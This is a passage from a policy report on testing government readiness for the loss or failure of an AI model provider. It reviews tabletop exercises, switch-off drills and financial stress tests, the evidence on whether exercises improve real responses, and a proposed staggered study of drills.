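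The evidence for the registry comes mostly from analogies. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, and international health rules require states to report dangerous outbreaks within set times. Those systems had decades to build trust, and they deal with events that are easier to classify than many AI failures. Even so, countries' ability to carry out the health rules lags behind their formal commitments.

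A registry for one government's agencies would be considerably easier to set up than the one Mengesha proposes, which rival companies and states would have to join voluntarily. A central office can order agencies to file plans, then read them all and demand changes, and contracts can bind the providers. Mengesha's minimum version needs a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises. The exercises are probably the most essential part, since they can show that a plan that looks sound on paper can't be carried out.

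## Running a cross-agency exercise or stress test

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their response to a scenario without touching live systems. The discussion can show that two people each think the other has the power to suspend a model, or that nobody knows whom to call at the provider on a Sunday. It costs little, and even very senior officials can usually spare half a day. But if a benefits office's technology chief says that the office would be running on its second model within an hour, the discussion can't test whether she is right.

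A switch-off drill tests that claim. Staff disconnect a live system, or a copy of one, from its provider and see whether it keeps working on its fallback. They may find an expired password, or a bug like the one in the LiteLLM gateway. But a drill at one agency can't show what happens when six agencies want the same spare capacity, and it gives no practice to the senior officials who would have to approve a wider shutdown.

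A stress test puts many agencies through the same severe scenario and compares their measured results with a pass mark. It can show which agency is weakest and which plans conflict. If the agencies estimate their results on paper instead of measuring them, the comparison is only as reliable as those estimates.

American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts the American focus on discussion-based tabletop exercises with the British practice of ordering attacks on banks' real systems. A government can combine these methods to prepare for the loss of an AI provider. Each affected agency runs a drill, the people in charge make their decisions during the drills, and a central office scores everyone against the same criteria.

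### From the question to the retest

1. Choose a question that the exercise can answer with a no, such as whether the benefits office could keep deciding claims for a week without its main provider. An exercise meant to "raise awareness" can hardly fail.
2. Pick the scenario from the map of dependencies, starting with the provider, cloud or contractor whose loss would do the most harm. Mondo Visione's *SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VIII Exercise Tests Readiness For Polycrisis Incidents* (2026) describes a financial industry exercise that combined a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage of market infrastructure and a cyberattack. Overlapping events strain staff realistically, but it is easier to trace a bad result to its cause if they start at different times.
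3. Invite the providers and contractors. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, suggested after a British simulation that financial firms consider including their crucial suppliers in scenario tests. Only the provider can say how much spare capacity it would really have.
4. Write the timed events, which emergency planners call injects. Each one specifies when something happens, who learns of it and what they should do. Only the organisers, usually called controllers, see the full list.
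5. Set the measures and pass marks before anyone starts. Otherwise, officials will be tempted to treat whatever the agencies achieve as good enough.
6. Run the exercise with observers who record times and don't help. The controllers need the power to stop it if a real service is in danger.
7. Publish an after-action report. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), the report on a national cyber exercise held that April, is dated September. A wrong phone number shouldn't wait five months, so agencies should get a list of urgent corrections within days. The public version can leave out details that would help an attacker.
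8. Give every correction to a named official, with a deadline and a budget.
9. Retest whatever failed. Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019) reports that Britain's 2018 financial exercise showed that the sector had carried out the previous exercise's recommendations.

### CISA's AI exercises in 2024

CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024. The first, on 13 June, was also the first exercise the federal government had held with private companies on responding to AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. The agency named 13 companies that took part, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. CyberScoop (2024) reports that the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

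The scenario was a cybersecurity incident in a system that uses AI, and participants worked through how they would share information and respond together. CISA's listed aims for the series included comparing companies' procedures for a multi-stage incident and finding weak points in industry and government plans. The second exercise tested a draft of CISA's AI playbook, this time with critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their work. Testing a plan before publishing it is good practice because a draft is easier to change than an agreed procedure.

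Both exercises were about security, where cooperation is easier to rehearse because the company and the government have a common opponent in an attack. When a provider withdraws a model or makes it worse with an update, the provider itself may be at fault, or in a legal dispute with the agencies that need its help. The five federal agencies that CISA named as participants in June all work in defence, intelligence or law enforcement, so that exercise gave little practice to the kind of office that would have to decide benefit claims without its model.

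Attacks have remained a common theme in government exercises. In April 2024, more than 2,200 participants in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* practised responding to an attack on cloud resources. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 with 14 senior executives from technology companies. In its scenario, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond, and the Army asked which existing AI tools could help its defenders. The Pentagon was still trying to replace Claude in its classified systems at the time, but the exercise, as the Army describes it, was about using AI tools rather than losing them.

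### How financial supervisors test banks

Financial supervisors have more experience testing many organisations against one scenario. In January 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) launched a test in which every preventive measure had failed and a cyberattack had severely affected the databases of each bank's core systems. Banks therefore had to show what they would do next and couldn't answer that their defences would have stopped the attack.

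The test covered 109 banks, according to the European Central Bank (2024). All answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. A sample of 28 also had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems and prove that it had worked, and supervisors visited them. So about a quarter of the banks did something like a switch-off drill, while the other 81 were assessed mostly on written evidence.

Each bank had to show that it could start its crisis plan, inform customers and suppliers, work out which services the attack affected, and keep operating with workarounds. It also had to show that it could restore its backups, coordinate with critical suppliers, get the affected areas running again and revise its plans afterwards.

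When the test ended in July, the ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve some of them. It said banks should be able to meet their own recovery objectives, properly assess their dependence on critical technology suppliers, and adequately estimate their losses. The announcement gave no common pass mark and no count of how many banks fell short. The results fed into the ECB's yearly review of each bank but did not affect its guidance on how much capital a bank should hold. Supervisors gave each bank feedback and planned to follow up. Some banks had already fixed their shortcomings or planned to.

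A government could copy this design by asking for documents on all twenty critical systems and running real drills on five or six. Unlike a bank that restores the same system from a backup, an agency that switches providers gets a different model, so it has to measure whether the answers are still right as well as whether the system is running. The central office also needs authority like the ECB's, because an agency with a weak fallback has good reason to decline a drill.

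The Bank of England's cyber stress tests are voluntary and exploratory. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes two completed tests. In 2022, providers and users of a retail payment scheme modelled a disruption that damaged the accuracy of payment data. In 2024, firms modelled disruption to wholesale services, which financial institutions provide to one another. They supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. FIN, a financial news service, lists three versions of the 2024 scenario: a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one and a longer one. Starting with a suspicion is useful in AI exercises too, because officials may have to decide whether to suspend a model before they know anything is wrong with it.

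The 2024 test found that firms were good at modelling scenarios but didn't fully understand the Bank's "impact tolerance", its limit on how much disruption to payments the financial system can bear. The test also found that some wholesale payment services are so complex that customers may not be able to move to a substitute (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). A system built around one AI model can have the same problem.

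The 2022 test led the Bank to revise the impact tolerance. It also showed that firms should plan both to find another way to deliver the payment and to soften the effects of a disruption, for instance by giving credit. Both lessons apply fairly easily to government work. A benefits ministry could decide that nobody without other income may wait more than five days for money, and an office that can't decide claims in time could pay an advance. The ministry would then judge the exercise by how many people wait longer than five days, however the office pays them.

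### Plans for AI scenarios in finance

The UK Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, called for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. The Bank's deputy governor replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), which rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and said it was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. The Bank was also developing simulations to learn when AI agents that trade in financial markets might all act alike and make a crisis worse.

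The Bank has since announced that its 2027 stress test will include a scenario on frontier AI (the most capable models), according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In December 2026, financial authorities are due to practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents involving such models. However, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank had not decided by October whether its next exercise on the whole financial system would be about AI.

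The 2027 scenario, as described so far, seems to treat advanced AI mainly as a weapon for attackers, so it may reveal little about what happens when a bank's own model stops working or gives bad advice. UK Finance, the banking trade body, says a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, a risk closer to the concern of public agencies.

The stress test that the Bank launched in April 2026 is more relevant to the loss of an AI provider because it covers disruption to a cloud provider and other suppliers. Its scenario is aligned with that year's industry-wide simulation, which took place in October. The findings are due in summer 2027.

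The same month, a real cloud failure hit British banks. King (2026), in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, writes that customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those who reported problems on 20 October. The consultant Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, attributes the outage to a power problem in a single Google data-centre zone in London and says it also disrupted courts. The Bank can compare what firms predict in the stress test with what happened to them that day. A government can make the same comparison after a real outage of a few hours, which serves as a partial drill it didn't have to organise, if its agencies record when they noticed the failure and when they switched to a fallback.

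Suppliers also have to take part. The Treasury Committee wanted the finance ministry to put major AI and cloud companies under direct supervision by the end of 2026, and criticised the ministry in April for not committing to this, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Neely reports that four cloud providers came under direct supervision on 13 July. This supervision should make it easier to bring a supplier into a test, but going by Neely's account, it doesn't yet extend to companies that only make models.

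### A week without the main provider

Suppose a government has followed the earlier advice on caps and fallbacks. Its twenty critical systems are split 6, 6, 4 and 4 among providers A, B, C and D, and each provider has reserved capacity for two more systems in an emergency. A's six systems help with ambulance dispatch, benefit claims, housing aid, residence permits, customs declarations and a tax helpline. The exercise tests whether these six services could get through seven days without A.

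The controllers block A's model in copies of the six systems, and staff use the copies to work through old cases, so the exercise does not affect anyone's ambulance or benefit. It takes three real days, one each for the loss of the provider, the slowdown and the wrong advice. The controllers calculate the rest of the week from the speeds they measure.

| Time in the scenario | What the controllers do | What participants should do |
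|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Block A's model in all six systems | Notice, tell the central office and start the fallbacks |
| Monday 10:00 | Have A's representative say that nobody knows when service will return | Declare a shared incident and stop waiting for A |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Limit B to the capacity it has reserved | Put the most urgent services first and move others to C or D |
| Thursday 09:00 | Make B's and C's models misread the same residence rule | Find the error by checking files, then hold refusals |
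| Saturday 02:00 | Make the lead official unreachable | Have the deputy take over |
| Next Monday 09:00 | Restore A's model | Return each system only after it passes its test cases |

On Monday, four of the six offices (benefits, housing, permits and customs) turn out to have chosen B as their fallback, because B's model did best on their own test cases. Ambulance dispatch moves to C and the tax helpline to D. B has spare capacity on Tuesday, so everything works. The scenario assumes that by Wednesday A's commercial customers have taken up the rest of B's capacity. B now supplies only what it has reserved, which is enough for two systems, so each of the four gets half of what it needs. That evening the lead moves permits to C and customs to D, which each had room for one more system.

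The benefits office from the earlier example gets 1,000 new claims a day and can decide only 300 by hand. On Monday it works by hand for four hours and decides 150 claims, then switches to B and decides 500 more. On Wednesday B can help with only 500 claims, and staff who would otherwise be waiting for it decide another 150 by hand. On Thursday the lead orders offices to hold all refusals from midday. A fifth of claims are normally refused.

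| Day | Claims decided | Backlog at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 650 | 350 |
| Tuesday | 1,000 | 350 |
| Wednesday | 650 | 700 |
| Thursday | 875 | 825 |
| Friday | 800 | 1,025 |

The backlog is less than a third of what the office would have built up working only by hand. At the same catch-up rate as before, clearing it takes 11 working days instead of 35.

The controllers simulate Thursday's wrong advice by replacing some of the models' answers with prepared ones. For both models, the prepared answers count a claimant's residence from the day of arrival, but the rule counts it from the day of registration. Benefits, housing and permits all use this rule, and the share of their files with a serious error rises from 2% to 10%. Comparing B's answer with C's won't reveal the mistake, so staff have to find it in the original files.

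Each of the three offices checks five files an hour and reports the result. The central office raises an alarm when the three together find five errors in the same half-day. If everyone does this perfectly, the alarm has a 73% chance of going off by 13:00 and a 93% chance by the end of the day. A half-day deadline would therefore fail a perfect team more than a quarter of the time by chance, so a full working day is fairer.

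For the last measure, the benefits office runs the fallback on the same 400 closed cases it uses to test its main model. The main model gets 12 of them wrong, or 3%. The pass mark for a fallback is 20, or 5%. Here are the results of the imaginary exercise:

| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the central office knows that A is down | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Time for ambulance dispatch to switch | 5 minutes | **22 minutes (fail)** |
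| Time for the benefits office to switch | 1 working day | 4 hours |
| Time to detect the shared wrong advice | 1 working day | 3 hours |
| Benefits backlog on Friday | 1,500 claims | 1,025 claims |
| Errors in 400 test cases, B at normal speed | 20 | 18 |
| Errors in 400 test cases, B under load | 20 | **34 (fail)** |

The marks, five passes out of seven, shouldn't be averaged, because an average would hide how badly the dispatch centre failed. At 60 emergency calls an hour, the centre would have handled 22 calls without its tool before the fallback started, when the pass mark allowed for five. The delay occurred because only one supervisor could start the fallback and she was on the phone. Giving every shift supervisor that power would correct this and cost almost nothing.

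The 34 errors are more worrying because nobody had noticed them. When B slowed down, the contractor's software began sending some claims to a smaller, faster model, so claims kept moving but the answers got worse. A test that measured only speed and backlog would have missed this. The 18 errors in 400 cases at normal speed give only a rough estimate of the model's true error rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 7%.

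The after-action report would also recommend that the central office assign fallbacks in advance, so that four offices don't choose the same one again. The exercise should also measure the performance of the six systems that already ran on B. They were unaffected on Monday, but if B's new customers slow them down on Wednesday, the failure will affect twelve services instead of six.

### How a test can mislead

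Staff who know the date of a drill will prepare for it. If the dispatch centre had expected to lose its model at 09:00 on Monday, the supervisor would have been waiting to switch to the fallback, and the measured time might have been two minutes. The central office can announce the month and keep the day secret. It should tell a few safety staff beforehand, and where a surprise could hurt someone, it should run the drill on copies of the systems.

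A single successful drill is also weak evidence that a fallback works. A fallback that fails one time in five will pass a single drill 80% of the time, and three in a row about half the time. An agency would need 14 successes in a row to be about 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in five. Short monthly drills are therefore probably more useful than one large annual exercise, at least for systems that have to switch within minutes.

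The people who write the scenario may also make it too easy, especially if their own department would look bad. Agencies will score well if the outage lasts only a morning or the substitute has unlimited capacity. Real cases can set the minimum difficulty. On a Friday night in June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost two models less than seven hours after the government's letter arrived. An exercise held on a weekday morning with a week's notice is easier than that. Pass marks can also be too low. If each agency sets its own, as banks set their own recovery objectives, the least ambitious agency will pass most easily.

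If the providers stay away, officials have to play them and will tend to imagine a helpful company that answers at once. In the example, each of the four offices could truthfully have reported that B had agreed to take over its work. The conflict appeared only because B was there to say how much capacity it had reserved for all of them together. Providers may fear losing business if they admit a weakness, so a contract should require them to take part and limit what the agencies can do with the answers. It should also require the provider to send an engineer, since a salesperson is unlikely to know how the company would ration its capacity.

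Voluntary tests can mislead because the weakest organisations, which have the most to lose from taking part, may decline. The central office should publish how many of the critical systems it tested and how many passed. A report that all six tested systems passed means much less if the owners of four others declined to take part.

Agencies can write an after-action report and mark every correction as complete without ever finding out whether the corrections work. A new rule that any supervisor may start the fallback doesn't help if the newly authorized supervisors don't have the password. British regulators wrote in 2025 that their tests "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses", according to American Banker, which suggests that some weaknesses persist after they are reported. Agencies should keep a correction open until they repeat the same drill without warning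 and meet the pass mark they missed.

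## Whether exercises improve the response to real failures

Correcting a fault found in a drill helps an office pass the next drill and probably helps it cope when a provider really fails, but there is little evidence of the benefit in real failures. No known published study compares how practised and unpractised public bodies handled the loss of an AI model. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, ambulance services and public health agencies.

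Participants' opinions are the weakest evidence that an exercise works, because people who spend a day on one tend to think it was worthwhile. Tests of knowledge or skill are better evidence, faults found and corrected are better still, and performance in a later emergency is best. Many researchers use a similar scale, the Kirkpatrick model, which runs from participants' reactions through learning and behaviour to results.

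### Opinions and test scores

*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* is typical of the weakest kind of evidence, participants' own assessments. It reports that after a tabletop exercise, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They could not yet know this, so their agreement is mainly evidence that they found the exercise useful.

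*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) is the broadest review, covering 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. Right after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures, felt more confident and better understood their own and their partners' roles. It was unclear whether these gains lasted or led to a better response, because only a few of the studies covered real emergencies.

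*Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) reviewed 17 observational studies and found that improvements often lasted up to six months. In one study, doctors' average score on a quiz about sorting patients by urgency rose from 49% before training to 73% four months after it, but only 14 of the 42 participants took the later quiz. In another, emergency department staff did weekly drills averaging seven minutes for 26 weeks. They carried out more of the critical actions but did not become significantly faster. An ambulance service that needs to switch models within minutes should therefore measure speed separately. The reviewers rated the risk of bias in the 17 studies as high to very high, so this is only weak support for short, frequent drills.

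Studies of emergency exercises, even full-scale ones, rarely examine a real emergency. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of exercises that mobilised staff and equipment from several organisations. All were observational, and only one followed responders into a real event. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of tabletop exercises. It classed three as measuring "results", but two of those measured changes inside organisations, such as hospital preparedness scores and repeat courses, and only the third concerned a real emergency.

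| Review | Exercises covered | Studies | Studies of a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skryabina and colleagues, 2017 | Health emergencies of all kinds | 86 | "Only a few" |
| Pek and colleagues, 2023 | Full-scale exercises | 20 | 1 |
| Baxter and colleagues, 2026 | Hospital training for incidents with many injured children | 17 | 0 |
| Prashanth and colleagues, 2026 | Tabletop exercises for ambulance and other pre-hospital care | 13 | 1 |

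Mahdi and Jafri have "no doubt" that exercises are an excellent tool, though they also call for more rigorous evaluation. Their *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 articles, according to Evidence Aid's *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* (2024). Their certainty is hard to reconcile with the quality of studies on exercises. Chambers, Khan and colleagues assessed 15 studies in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025), and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria.

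Large emergencies are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that, with few events to study, researchers can make little use of statistics to find out what leads to a good response.

### Whether anyone corrects the faults

An exercise can help even if participants forget everything they learned, provided that somebody corrects the faults it revealed. In *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022) looked for such corrections in 22 published studies. Thirteen reported corrections that organisations had made or planned, and nine reported none, though some hospitals may have made corrections without publishing them. Ledbury and colleagues concluded that researchers had paid more attention to carrying out the exercise than to improving the response plans.

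CISA's Cyber Storm exercises began in 2006, and the 2024 report on the ninth exercise suggests that some weaknesses persist. It says that organisations "continue to identify points of failure" in their incident planning and that participants did not understand federal coordination arrangements well. But the report has no section on what became of earlier recommendations, so a reader can't tell which faults are old or how many corrections were completed.

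One of the 2024 findings was that many cloud customers were surprised by how little their provider could see of their data and systems during an incident. An agency could make the same mistake by expecting an AI provider to know which of the agency's decisions a faulty model had affected.

Britain's Exercise Cygnus is unusual because completed corrections were counted and a real emergency followed soon afterwards. In October 2016, more than 950 people from government, the health service and local bodies spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic.

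When ministers met to discuss pandemic planning in February 2017, nobody mentioned that conclusion. They asked for a new board to carry out the improvements, but their own committee never met again. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring, but the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Officials had moved to planning for Britain to leave the EU without a deal, though the Inquiry found that the work would have been late anyway.

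In the three years and eight months to June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government fully addressed eight of the 22 lessons and partly addressed six, according to a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published. It was still working on the other eight. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 by the time the pandemic began. The unfinished work in both places included expanding social care capacity, which earlier exercises had also identified as a weakness.

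Finishing all 22 would still have left large gaps. Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the disease early, and no British exercise before 2020 tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Only eight of 42 local emergency planning groups took part. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only in 2020, through another body's legal action. A government that rehearses only AI outages would similarly have no practice in finding a model that has quietly started giving wrong answers.

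The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its past exercises. This is plausible but can't be tested. Cygnus provides firmer evidence that an exercise can correctly identify a dangerous weakness and still change very little. Britain's financial sector, however, did act on the lessons of an earlier exercise. The Inquiry recommended holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and having outside experts challenge the planning. It also wanted ministers to do more to ensure that departments act on the lessons.

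### A bombing two months after the rehearsal

Only one study in Pek's review examined a real event, a school shooting in Colorado six months after a full-scale exercise. Researchers measured how responders carried out their tasks, how long they took and how many victims died. But one shooting can't show how the same people would have performed without practice.

The Manchester Arena bombing is a slightly better test, because only some of the staff who responded had recently taken part in an exercise. On 22 March 2017, health staff in Manchester held a tabletop exercise called Elsa. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, they handled 187 simulated casualties in real time. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

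Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the Manchester attack, and interviewed 21 of them. Their paper, *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, concluded that there was "strong objective evidence" that the exercises had improved the response.

The survey doesn't support such a strong claim. It compared 36 people who had taken part in a recent exercise with 50 who hadn't, on 18 main measures, and the groups differed clearly on only one. Those who had taken part rated their personal training for the incident 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for the others. That difference is too large to be a chance result of making 18 comparisons. But the two groups rated the effectiveness of their own response almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94. All of these ratings are self-assessments, and respondents chose whether to answer. Some of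 the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. Ledbury and colleagues commented that any difference in performance between staff who did and didn't attend "remains elusive".

However, comparing individuals could easily overlook the main benefit, because a shared plan helps even staff who missed the exercise. In March the hospitals had tested a new plan for distributing casualties, and one interviewee said that commanders would not have used it on the night of the attack without the confidence they gained from Socrates. Another interviewee said that the blood transfusion service had fixed some simple problems between the exercise and the attack, which let staff concentrate on getting blood to patients.

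These accounts are more convincing than the survey because they describe a specific change and how it helped. The exercises probably did improve the hospitals' response, but nobody knows by how much. The survey covered only health workers, so it is weak evidence about the police or fire service. It is also unclear how long the benefit would have lasted. One participant had panicked for the first few minutes before finding a card with instructions, and wondered whether things would have gone as well six months after the exercise.

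The live exercise also seems to have helped more people than the discussion. Of the staff who took part in Socrates, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five (38%) for Elsa. Prashanth and colleagues count the Manchester study as evidence for tabletop exercises, but most of the reported benefit came from the live one. The numbers are small and the two exercises had different participants, so this is only modest support for running switch-off drills as well as discussions. Ledbury and colleagues give a practical reason for such drills, which is that people who only pretend to fetch a key during an exercise may discover in a real emergency that they don't know where it is.

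Hospital staff treat injured people every day, so their exercises mostly teach them to coordinate skills they already use. But caseworkers may have lost the skill of deciding claims by hand, and a one-day exercise is unlikely to restore it.

### Exercises on AI with European officials

The most detailed recent evidence on AI comes from three tabletop exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation RAND developed the exercises with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet.

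In the first of two turns, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The officials could at least pressure the developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring a single company no longer worked.

The officials had no agreed threshold for when AI incidents became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They also relied on the developer's own account of the model's risks, which was voluntary and could have been biased. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. International negotiations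 were too slow to help.

Participants wanted agreed thresholds, regular reviews of cyber defences and independent experts who could evaluate models. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than general warnings or silence. They also suggested using public funding and procurement to get more information from developers, which agencies can already do when they write contracts.

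These findings support two measures proposed earlier, the shared thresholds and the map of dependencies, because they suggest that senior officials in three countries would need both in a crisis. But the designers built some of the difficulties into the scenario. For example, they decided that the government had backed the developer, so it isn't surprising that officials found it awkward to act against the company. The scenario was also about criminals misusing a model, rather than public services losing one.

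The exercises exposed gaps, but Shamir and colleagues report no later test of whether the participants or their governments perform better. One test would be to agree on thresholds for declaring a crisis, then run a similar exercise with the same officials and with others who had not taken part before. If both groups declared a crisis equally quickly, their speed would be mostly due to the thresholds. If the experienced group was much faster, practice probably helped too.

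### Failure drills in computing

Large computing services have gone further than most governments by deliberately breaking parts of their own live systems. Netflix's engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when staff can fix any problems. Google runs regular disaster tests in which teams disable real systems.

Drills like these have an advantage over tabletop exercises because they test software as well as people. Officials would not have found the bug in the LiteLLM gateway by talking through a scenario, for example. Software fixes also last until somebody changes the program, whereas staff gradually forget what they practised.

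Most of the evidence that these drills reduce real outages comes from the companies that run them, which have more reason to publish successes than failures. The comparison with government is also imperfect, because Netflix's spare servers do exactly the same job as the ones that fail, while an agency's second model may not.

### A study that governments could run

In 2017 Public Health England (PHE) planned to compare ordinary and modified versions of a tabletop exercise. It would follow up participants after six and 12 months and look at how they had handled any real incident in the meantime. Such a study can't measure responses to real incidents if none occur during the follow-up period.

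AI outages are much more common than bombings or pandemics, with about 26 a year for Claude alone, though nearly all of those were partial. If even two or three a year are long enough for agencies to switch to a fallback, a government could measure the effect of drills by staggering them:

1. Choose offices that already have a working fallback and the same written instructions. Leave out ambulance dispatch and similar services, which should hold their drills immediately.
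2. Draw lots for the order in which offices hold their first drill, separately for each provider. Otherwise the best-run offices might volunteer to go first and make the drills look more effective than they are. Offices that share staff or a contractor should go at the same time.
3. Hold unannounced switch-off drills for one group of offices each quarter until all have had one. A central team could hardly drill every office at once anyway, so a random order costs little.
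4. During every real outage, have software record when the model stopped and when the fallback took over. Afterwards, recheck a random sample of the decisions that each office made on its fallback.
5. Compare offices that have and haven't had a drill during the same outage, so that differences in the severity of outages don't distort the result.

Suppose 24 offices use provider A, and a different group of six holds its drill in each of January, April, July and October. When A fails in May, 12 offices have had a drill and 12 have not. Nine of the offices that have had a drill switch within the time limit, compared with four of the others. If drills had no effect, a gap at least this large in favour of the drilled offices would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the result would be encouraging but far from conclusive.

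A larger study would give a clearer answer. The government would need about 20 offices in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, an increase in the success rate from a third to three-quarters. It would need about 90 in each half to detect an increase from 50% to 70%. Few governments have that many comparable offices on one provider, so most would have to combine results from several outages and providers. The first outage gives the cleanest comparison, because afterwards even the offices that have not held a drill have had some practice.

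As in Manchester, some of the benefit may spread to offices that have never held a drill, since they might phone one that has and ask what to do. This would help the public but make the drills look less effective than they are, so the offices should record any such help.

The study would provide less evidence about provider withdrawals and faulty updates because they are rarer than outages. To study these, the central office could wait until some months after the first groups' drills, then plant the same errors in copies of every office's system and measure how long staff take to find them. This simulation would be weaker evidence than a real failure.

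The government could also compare discussion with practice by giving half of the offices a tabletop exercise in place of their first drill. If those offices did just as well in the next outage, the government could save the cost of many drills. Officials should publish the measures and pass marks before the first outage and commit to publishing the results, even if they show that the drills made no difference.
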